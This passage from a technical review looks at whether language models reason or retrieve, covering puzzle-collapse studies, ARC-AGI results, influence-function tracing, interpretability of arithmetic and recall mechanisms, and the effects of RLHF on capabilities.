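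In the study that Marcus considers vindicated and Bubeck considers wrong, Apple researchers used puzzles of adjustable size to try to separate difficulty from familiarity. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so 5 discs need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. The other puzzles were Blocks World and a game of jumping checkers.

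Shojaee and colleagues compared models that write a long chain of thought with close relatives that do not, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3. They let them write up to 64,000 tokens and took 25 samples for each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move. The results fell into three regimes:

1. On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens.
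2. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better.
3. On large puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both.

Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of room to write more. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, did not help. Solution length did not predict failure either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect the reason is that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, the explanation one would expect from Kambhampati's hypothesis.

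*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, made several objections. The clearest is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and counted them as failures. This was a mistake, but it does not affect the smaller puzzles.

Lawsen also argued that the models reached their token limit, or stopped because they expected to reach it. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 discs but not for 15. However, most models collapsed before 9 discs, and the final list of moves for 8 discs takes only about 2,600 tokens. The limit cannot explain these early collapses, as Lawsen acknowledged in a revised version. He proposed that models chose to cut long answers short, and quoted one model's statement that it would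 stop "to avoid making this too long".

When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for a 15-disc Tower of Hanoi, several models produced a correct one. But he ran only a few trials and, more importantly, writing such a program is a standard exercise in programming courses, and many copies are online. A model could recall one without being able to carry out its steps, so this result does not show that the model's reasoning was intact.

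*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested both complaints on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, the team reduced the length of each answer by asking for only a few moves at a time and continuing from the new position. The model still began to fail at around 8 discs. Two copies of the model working together in dialogue did worse, and often moved discs back and forth without end. On River Crossing, where the team used only solvable cases, the model handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. It found 4 or 5 pairs with a boat for three much harder, because very few sequences of moves work. So of the two best-known failures that Apple reported, the one on River Crossing came largely from unsolvable test cases, while the one on the Tower of Hanoi was at least partly real.

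Petty et al. (2026) found a similar result on a different task, RELIC. As the problems became more complex, even the most advanced reasoning models they tested wrote fewer reasoning tokens and switched from following an algorithm to guessing.

Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have Apple's problem, and said in the same interview that it would be interesting to revisit Apple's results. His claim is a prediction by someone who knows the models well, without a published rerun to support it. It may well be right, given how far GPT-5.4 got with lines of people. Kambhampati would also expect newer models to handle longer problems before failing. He thinks Apple found the models' "inference horizon", the number of steps up to which their training lets them imitate a procedure, and that further training extends it. To decide between the two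 views, someone would have to show either that the new models fail at some greater length or that length no longer affects their performance.

### Puzzles built to resist memorisation

The puzzles in Chollet's ARC-AGI series are all meant to be new to the solver, rather than altered versions of familiar ones. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe the aim as measuring generalisation from a few examples on novel tasks.

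Language models struggled with these puzzles for years, but they no longer do. In December 2025 the best commercial model scored 37.6% on the second version, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. OpenAI reports 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the foundation's 2026 competition, whose entries have to run offline. The best entry a year earlier had scored 24%.

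A correct grid does not show which rule a model used. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), a study by Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, examined this with ConceptARC, a set of similar puzzles built around simple ideas such as "inside and outside". In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. A person who sees this rule could apply it to objects of any size, shape or colour. But if the top and bottom objects in the examples all happen to be red, "remove whatever is red" also fits, and may give the right grid in the test. The group found that reasoning models could do very well on such puzzles with surface-level shortcuts.

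The model had to find a rule that fits new examples, so these shortcuts are not memorisation, but the rule it found is narrower than the one the designer had in mind. As in learning theory, the examples alone did not determine the rule. The Santa Fe result shows that a high score on new puzzles can overstate how far a model's solution would generalise.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, makes shortcuts harder by replacing the grids with small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal by trying things out. People find this easy, according to the foundation. At the launch, every leading model scored below 1%, as Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. Scores then rose very quickly:

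| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's set-up | 99.9% |

OpenAI compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but its footnote about a special set-up applies only to Astra. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) instead compares Sol's score with Astra's 62.7%, which is fairer and still shows an eightfold rise.

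The two set-ups differ in what Astra could keep between moves. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the difference to this surrounding software. The software does account for the last 37 points, but it solves nothing by itself. It lets the model keep using its own earlier working. The gap is therefore evidence that Astra needs written working, in the broad sense, but not that it needs an outside reasoning program.

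The jump in scores can't come from reciting stored solutions if the test games were new to Astra, and the foundation does not publish the games behind these scores. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The foundation reports that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, in a shorthand it invented. Astra appears to have worked out how the games work.

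But Astra was released six months after ARC-AGI-3 launched, and the foundation had published demonstration games. A developer could have built thousands of games in the same style and rewarded a model for winning them. OpenAI says the changes to the set-up do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement does not cover what the training contained. The foundation's own competition shows how much targeted work can achieve. Tufa Labs won an early round with a small open model that played by writing and running Python code and, by Faisal's account, later won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

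If Astra did train on similar games, its score would still show generalisation, but only to new games of a known type. The designers hoped to measure broader generalisation, though even this is much more than approximate retrieval is usually thought to allow. Pixel Magazine reports that Chollet, who had long doubted that language models could adapt to anything new, said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for human-level AI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and felt vindicated that it builds symbolic models of its surroundings. He thinks the main question is how robust that ability is. Like other reasoning models, Astra is poor evidence about what language models can learn from text and human feedback alone.

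### What a failure proves

People also do worse when a familiar problem changes. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. People judge whether an argument is valid less accurately when its conclusion contradicts their beliefs, much as models have trouble with a minority legal rule. Nobody concludes from these results that people cannot reason. A drop in accuracy on an altered problem shows that familiarity helps, which would also be true of a system that can reason.

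Jiang and Zhai borrow the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between knowing a language and using it on a particular occasion. Someone who knows the grammar can still lose track of a long sentence. Similarly, a failed test shows that a model does not apply a rule reliably under those conditions, but not whether the model lacks the rule, misread the problem or lost its place.

Some failures are better explained by a habit from the training text than by difficulty. One is moving a knight illegally in a strange position. It is normal to play worse in such a position, but a competent human player still knows how a knight moves, and Pleiss and colleagues cite evidence that people keep to the rules on unfamiliar boards. Another is scoring below chance, as GPT-3.5 did on "none of the others", because lack of knowledge alone would give a score near chance. A third is playing a move after just having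 shown that it is disastrous.

Some failures disappear when the model has more room to write, as most of GPT-5.4's did. These failures are evidence about immediate answers, and they support the view that models need written working, not that they cannot reason. A failure that persists with ample working and a simple rule, like the Tower of Hanoi at 8 discs, is stronger evidence of an inability to reason, but only for the models tested. For example, GPT-5.5's score of 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 was a poor predictor of how OpenAI's next models would perform within months.

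Pleiss and colleagues propose two experiments that would help interpret their results. The first would give the scattered positions to human players, to show how much of the decline in move quality is due to the positions being harder. The second would have models choose from a complete list of legal moves. If a model then played well, its problem would be working out which moves are legal. If it still played no better than chance, it would be largely unable to tell good moves from bad ones in unfamiliar positions.

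## Tracing answers to training documents and internal mechanisms

A model that solves the florist's tulip problem is doing more than reciting the baker's problem, but its answer doesn't show how it solved the new one. Some researchers estimate which training documents made an answer more likely. Others trace the calculation through the network's layers.

### How much a document contributes to an answer

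Feldman's measure of memorisation compares models trained with and without a given example, but retraining a large model for each of millions of web pages would take too much compute. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining.

Training on a document $z$ moves the network's weights slightly in the direction that makes the document more probable. One can also calculate which direction would make a particular answer $q$ more probable. If the two directions agree, the document supports the answer. The estimate is

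$$I(z,q) = g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

where $g_z$ and $g_q$ are gradients, lists with one number per weight that encode the two directions. $H$ records how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights move. Suppose a network had only two weights, and the loss curved a hundred times more sharply along the first. A document that pushed equally on both would have a hundred times more influence on an answer that depended on the second weight, because the rest of the training data would hardly resist that change.

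For 7 billion weights, $H$ has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so researchers approximate it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, treated the network's layers as independent and left attention out of the calculation. They checked the method on a fine-tuning dataset, where retraining was practical. Removing the most influential documents lowered accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random.

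They then studied two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Scoring all the pre-training text for one question would have taken about as much computation as pre-training, so they used a sample of 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens). Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them wrongly, and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions were two-step sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, slopes of lines through two points, and simple equations, all types that the model got right at least 80% of the time. The models wrote out their working. They had learned to follow instructions by imitating examples, but the study measured only the influence of pre-training text.

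For each question, the team searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which may explain its lower figure. One asked when the Beinecke Library opened.

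For the mathematical questions, the influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. The top 100 documents included the slope formula, $(y_2-y_1)/(x_2-x_1)$, in code or ordinary notation for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One of these documents was a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, even when the numbers differed. Different factual questions mostly relied on different documents, and each document usually had more influence on the answer than in the mathematical questions.

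Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample to see whether it contained answers to the mathematical questions. In documents outside the top 500, they found intermediate results for 13 of the 20 two-step sums, but only three such results for slopes and equations. The evidence that the models did not rely on available answers is therefore much stronger for the sums. The models might also depend on rare documents that the sample missed. The researchers consider this unlikely, partly because the documents they did find were so relevant, but they cannot rule it out.

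If they are right, the study partly supports each side in the dispute. Next-token prediction taught these models methods that work on new numbers, with no reward for correct answers, as someone who thinks text is enough would expect. But the methods were already in the text, and the overlap in influential documents appeared only between questions of the same type. Putting new numbers into the slope formula is close to filling in a template. Kambhampati could accept all of this and say that the models retrieve procedures as well as facts. The study does not show a model working out a procedure that no document contained.

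### Do influence estimates find the right documents?

A document may score highly because it resembles the question in irrelevant ways. For instance, a page full of $x_1$ and $y_1$ might score highly for a question about slopes only because it shares the notation. Ruis and colleagues tested for this with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no shared influence. They did find that the formatting of the steps explained some of the overlap among the reasoning questions.

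In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the method more strictly by controlling the training data. They trained small models with and without the sentences that show a particular grammatical pattern or mention a particular fact. For cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they checked whether influence estimates pointed to those sentences.

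On average they did, but the results varied widely. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the right pattern. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, while an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. Many of the other sentences were still relevant, since one like "the boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn about "himself".

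Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. With a model trained on Wikipedia and one common version of the method, 66% named only one of the two. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covered well only from 20.5% to 17.3%, possibly because the models could guess some answers from looser associations, or because the filter missed some ways of stating a fact. At least for models of this size, it is therefore too simple to say that a factual answer rests on the documents that state it.

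Sindlinger and colleagues point out that earlier work, including the Cohere study, did not isolate what it was trying to trace. Their own models were far smaller, and they trained each only once, so their percentages may not apply to a model with 35 billion weights. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks, and examining documents one at a time can miss their combined effect. A model may learn the slope formula from a thousand pages together, even if removing any one of them would change nothing.

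Retraining remains the best check. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about 5,700 GPU hours to apply it to 15 grammatical patterns. Sindlinger and colleagues looked for influential sentences that did not contain the pattern itself, and found that removing them lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number of random sentences. So influence estimates can find text that matters even when it doesn't resemble the question. A similar test for slopes would retrain the model without the documents that teach the formula and check whether it can still find a slope.

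### Following an answer through the network

Even a complete list of influential documents would not show what the network does with a new question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. The team therefore trained a second network to reproduce the activity of the first using 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The team could then graph which features activated which others in producing an answer.

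The researchers gave the model the opening "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". It might have memorised this or gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The graph contained the second route. To check it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only stored a link from Dallas to Austin would not respond like this. But the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut and a two-step inference at the same time.

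The swap shows that the model used the intermediate step, even though it may also have read the answer in training. This result doesn't explain why models could not do the same with two invented facts.

The model found 36 + 59 by an unusual method:

1. One group of features estimated the size of the sum. It treated the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60 and arrived at a number near 92.
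2. Another group looked only at the last digits. It had stored the fact that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5.
3. Later features combined the two results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The first two steps happen in parallel, and neither produces the answer alone. The method also fails predictably. If the estimate had been 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, and the answer would have been wrong by 10.

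The feature for adding 6 and 9, an addition-table entry the model had memorised, was also active in text that contained no explicit sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped to predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. It was also active when the model had to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the team replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

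The same method can trace answers outside arithmetic. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a case in which the model read about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and had to suggest another symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances, and the graph traced this answer through features for pre-eclampsia, a disease of pregnancy. When the team suppressed those features, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis.

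These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The second network is an imperfect copy, and the method doesn't explain how the model determines which words to attend to. Swapping features in the original model is the best protection against being misled by the copy, but a mechanism that passes this test may be one of several. Queloz and Beckmann describe a study in which researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task by itself, and found several sets with little overlap.

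In every case, the model produced the answer in a single forward pass, without an outside program or written intermediate steps. But Claude 3.5 Haiku had already been through both pre-training and later training, so its mechanisms don't show which stage created them.

### When a collection of heuristics is a rule

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models do simple sums without fine-tuning on arithmetic. One was the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, which reads any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. To find the important neurons, the team replaced neurons' activity with activity recorded on a different sum and checked how the answer changed. In Llama 3, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough to produce most of the model's correct answers.

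Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of numbers in that range. Others responded, for example, when the first number was even. None could work out 226 − 68 alone, but each could rule out many wrong answers. If one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, a second favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results below 165, only 158 satisfies all three.

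The team sorted 91% of the important neurons into such patterns and tested the classification by switching neurons off. Switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched a given sum reduced accuracy almost to zero, while switching off random ones reduced it much less. The sums the model got wrong matched, if anything, more heuristics than the sums it got right, so its mistakes did not come from having too few. Together, though, those heuristics pushed the model slightly less strongly toward the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization" but a "bag of heuristics".

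They also followed one of the models, Pythia, through pre-training. The heuristics built up gradually and already accounted for most of its arithmetic at the earliest stage they examined. They saw no sudden switch from memorised answers to a general method like the one in the small network that learned addition modulo 113.

The heuristics may be more closely related than the word "bag" suggests. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found 28 neurons in one layer that add numbers in several kinds of question. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same neurons for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Different groups of these neurons track the sum on circles of different lengths, such as 2, 5 or 10. A circle of length 5 cannot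 distinguish 14 from 4, 9 or 19, but the other circles can. One neuron viewed alone might look like a heuristic for numbers with a certain remainder, but together the neurons look much more like an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues had considered earlier evidence for such circles and regarded them as only part of a more complex mechanism.

Feucht and colleagues checked their account by copying activity from a question about months into an ordinary sum. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the number they had predicted, or that number plus 100. The model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but in 63% of the tests on such failures it had computed the right sum, in this case 30, and then failed to turn it into a month. Despite sharing an adder across tasks, the model could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 12, which is the same problem as counting months.

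A collection of heuristics can include memorised pieces and still count as a rule. The addition that children learn at school relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, but it is general because the same table and the same way of carrying work at every position, however long the numbers are. Claude's method uses such a table but replaces carrying with an estimate. A rough estimate is enough for two-digit numbers. For 7,318 + 4,926, the model would have to estimate 12,244 to within about 5, which is nearly as hard as doing the sum, or find a separate way to get the middle digits.

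By this standard, Claude's method is a rule for small numbers and probably not for addition in general. It also fits neither side's description very well. Adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" is almost exactly what Marcus means by generalising by similarity, but the last-digit table is exact and also works in citations and astronomical tables. The limitation may matter less when a model writes out a long addition, because it then needs to add only a few digits at a time.

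Queloz and Beckmann propose a different test, meant for people who have to decide whether to trust a model. They say a model understands something if it contains mechanisms that track how the subject works, activates them in the right cases, and lets them determine the answer. The number of mechanisms doesn't matter. Llama's adder does well on the first condition but fails the last one on the months question, because the right sum doesn't always lead to the right month. Researchers can check each condition separately, but they have to do so for every ability, and so far they have done it for very few.

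### A single direction for reasoning

The mechanisms above are specific to particular tasks. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue for a much more general one, something like a dial that shifts models between recalling and reasoning and that experimenters can turn.

After each layer, a network's activity at the end of a question is a list of numbers, $h$, which one can picture as a point in space. Hong and colleagues averaged these points over questions that need reasoning, averaged them again over questions that need memory, and subtracted:

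$$r = \bar h_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar h_{\text{memory}}$$

The result is a direction $r$ that points from the recall group to the reasoning group. While the model was answering, they replaced $h$ with $h + \alpha r$. A positive $\alpha$ should push the model towards reasoning and a negative one towards recall. GPT-4o sorted the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, into the two groups, and its choices agreed well with people's ratings of a sample.

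The direction separated the two groups in all four model families, across subjects and languages. Pushing the models along it improved their answers to reasoning questions, though by very different amounts:

| Base model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 53.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2% → 44.7% | 61.9% → 63.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8% → 21.7% | 35.1% → 36.2% |
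| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3% → 16.5% | 11.5% → 12.3% |

Pushing the other way improved most scores on memory questions. These gains show that the direction affects the answers. However, the experimenters tuned the strength on separate questions and chose which way to push for each dataset, so the model did not have to identify the type of question.

The best evidence that the direction is related to reasoning comes from GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K with changed names and numbers. Pushing the models away from reasoning reduced their accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on the original problems. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and could rely on memory for those problems. Another possible explanation is that the altered problems are more sensitive to any disturbance.

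In three of the four families, the base model and the version trained to follow instructions showed very similar patterns along the direction. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that pre-training creates the direction. If so, the distinction between the two kinds of question does not depend on a later stage that rewards correct answers. But their models were small, and they did not test whether the direction improves long chains of thought.

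*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, August 2026) tested whether such a direction survives reinforcement learning. This matters for DiRL, a training method that computes the direction once and then uses it as a fixed guide. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with a public version that someone else had trained further with rewards based on GSM8K. The test used 200 mathematical and 200 factual questions of similar length.

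In both versions, the activity in the best layer separated the two groups with over 99% accuracy, but the direction that separated them had changed. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.45 across the layers, an angle of about 63 degrees, and the angle reached 80 degrees in the middle of the network. Some of the old direction remained, since two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions would almost always have a cosine very close to 0. The rest of the network's activity had also shifted, especially in the later layers, so the change may have little to do with reasoning in particular.

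In the same study, a program that looked only at which words each question contained, without access to the model, sorted 96% of the questions correctly. This simpler result may matter more for the original claim. Mathematical problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary, so a direction that separates them could partly represent "this looks like mathematics". Hong and colleagues' steering experiments are harder to explain this way, because steering along a direction that represented only vocabulary would not improve the answers. Nabi did no steering, so the study doesn't show whether pushing the further-trained model along the old direction would still improve its answers.

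## Models before and after training on human feedback

The mechanisms that researchers trace in a finished model could come from any stage of its training. To find out what RLHF contributes, researchers can give a model the same test before and after RLHF. Such comparisons are usually rough, because developers rarely apply RLHF alone. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which compares Meta's base models with their finished versions, warns that the difference also reflects imitation of example answers, safety filtering and formatting work.

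### A more useful model with the same exam scores

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues applied RLHF to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They had contractors compare the two models' answers to prompts from customers. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT, which has 175 billion weights like GPT-3, 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when the team gave GPT-3 an extra prompt to help it follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

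Reinforcement learning produced only part of this gain. GPT-3's ratings rose when it was given a good prompt, again when it was trained to imitate the contractors' example answers, and again with reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams written for people. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, with scores rising on some exams and falling on others. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that the base model scored 3–5% higher than the RLHF model on medical tests.

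An example from Ouyang and colleagues helps explain how a model can become much more useful without doing better in exams. They showed GPT-3 a short piece of code and asked what the list C in it was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice answers, as if it were writing an exam, and stopped there. InstructGPT explained the list's purpose, though not quite correctly. However, GPT-3 did answer the question in about half of its attempts.

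Suppose a base model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, incorrectly 10% of the time, and with useless text the other 60%. If RLHF only removed the useless text, the share of right answers would rise from 30% to 75%. The model's score on a multiple-choice exam would not change, because the format already rules out useless text and the base model would also score 75%. Exam-like tasks (classification and question answering) also made up only about 18% of OpenAI's customers' use, compared with about 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

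RLHF did improve GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular falsehoods, such as the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it improved greatly after RLHF. A likely reason is that a base model continues text as people would, and people repeat such sayings. However, OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data included questions from the test.

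When GPT-4's base model gave an answer a probability of 70%, it was right roughly 70% of the time. After post-training, its probabilities were much less reliable, which is unsurprising if RLHF multiplies each probability by a factor that depends on what raters like.

*FLASK* (2023) makes a cleaner comparison, using two versions of a small open model. Vicuna-13B was trained by imitation, and StableVicuna-13B is the same model with RLHF added. RLHF improved the model's logical thinking but worsened most of its other skills, perhaps because the feedback data were of lower quality than the examples Vicuna had imitated. So RLHF can affect how well a model reasons, even though GPT-4's exam average hardly changed.

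### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Meta (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training mostly changes its style, teaching it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a few good examples should be enough to turn a pre-trained model into an assistant.

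"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a base model with 65 billion weights that was trained, without reinforcement learning, to imitate exactly 1,000 answers, most of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. On 300 test prompts, people judged the resulting model, LIMA, at least as good as GPT-4 in 43% of cases and at least as good as DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained to imitate 52,000 lower-quality examples.

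This is good evidence that a thousand well-chosen examples can turn a base model into a pleasant assistant. It is weaker evidence about what RLHF adds, because LIMA and DaVinci003 started from different base models. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that a preference test may be a poor measure of reasoning.

Researchers trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school-level maths problems from GSM8K. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the GSM8K copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers to those problems, it chose the LIMA copy's 84% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24%. GPT-4o stood in for a human rater, and a person who checked the sums might have chosen differently. A reward model fitted to preferences like GPT-4o's would push a model towards chatty wrong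 answers.

Raghavendra and colleagues also classified the mistakes of models trained on different numbers of examples. Formatting mistakes had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes continued to fall with thousands more. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) describes a similar division in a model with a billion parameters, which learned the form of an answer from a small amount of imitation training and later improved its reasoning through rewards for correct answers. Neither experiment used RLHF.

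Whether these results refute the hypothesis depends on what "abilities" means. A model whose score rises from 14.7% to 46.5% when it is trained on a different thousand examples may have learned to reason better or to use reasoning ability it already had. Zhou and colleagues do not distinguish between these possibilities in their wording.

### How much later training has to add

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, a paper of February 2026, replaced the vague terms with a quantity. A task $T$ consists of a range of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs, such as school mathematics problems and a check of the final answer. The complexity of the task at performance level $\delta$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program $P$ that reaches that level:

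$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

If the program may use a language model's weights $\phi$ without counting their length, this becomes

$$C(T_\delta \mid \phi) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\phi) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it would have to understand English, but a program that can use a good language model might need little more than a prompt. The restated hypothesis is that for many useful tasks $C(T_\delta)$ is large and $C(T_\delta \mid \phi)$ is small.

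No method can compute the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones, which give an upper limit on the shortest program's length. Their programs contained a prompt, a set of training examples or a set of changes to the weights. They compressed the text using the language model itself. A token to which the model assigns a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about ten. Examples that the model already predicts well therefore take few bits to store.

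They tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and two sizes of Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion, on school mathematics (GSM8K), translation and following instructions. Without adaptation, these base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of about 545 bytes, most of it the script needed to run the model at all, raised the larger Olmo 3 to 72.2%. With 151 kilobytes, it reached 78.4%.

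Post-training then greatly shortened the programs. Before post-training, the smaller Olmo 3 needed a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) to reach its best mathematics score, and SmolLM3 needed about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of a complete new set of weights. Afterward, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits (just over a kilobyte) hardly improved either model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes it easy to reach the strong performance that pre-training made possible.

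But SmolLM3's best mathematics score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%, so among the programs the team found, post-training did more than make the same result easier to reach. The improvements cannot be attributed to RLHF, because the post-training data for both models included training material for the mathematics and instruction tests, and Olmo 3's post-training included RLVR.

A short program can also be very hard to find. For example, the parity rule for 50-bit strings takes only 50 bits to write down, but it is practically impossible to learn from strings and answers alone. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. Their results support the claim that most of the information needed for these tasks is in the weights before post-training, but they don't show how hard it is to find the rest.

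By the same measure, human rankings contain very little information. Ranking nine answers without ties gives at most $\log_2(9!) \approx 18.5$ bits, so all the rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected for 33,000 prompts would fit into about 76 kilobytes. That could be plenty for selecting among abilities a base model already has, but almost certainly far too little to teach mathematics from scratch.

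Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, takes a similar view, which he calls the elicitation theory. He argues that the base model limits what can be achieved, and that post-training has mostly been a way to reach that limit. He leaves open whether large-scale reinforcement learning goes further. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that RLHF changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, and so can damage them. RLHF is therefore not a separate layer that could be removed, as the word "superficial" might suggest.

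### When raters choose the wrong answer

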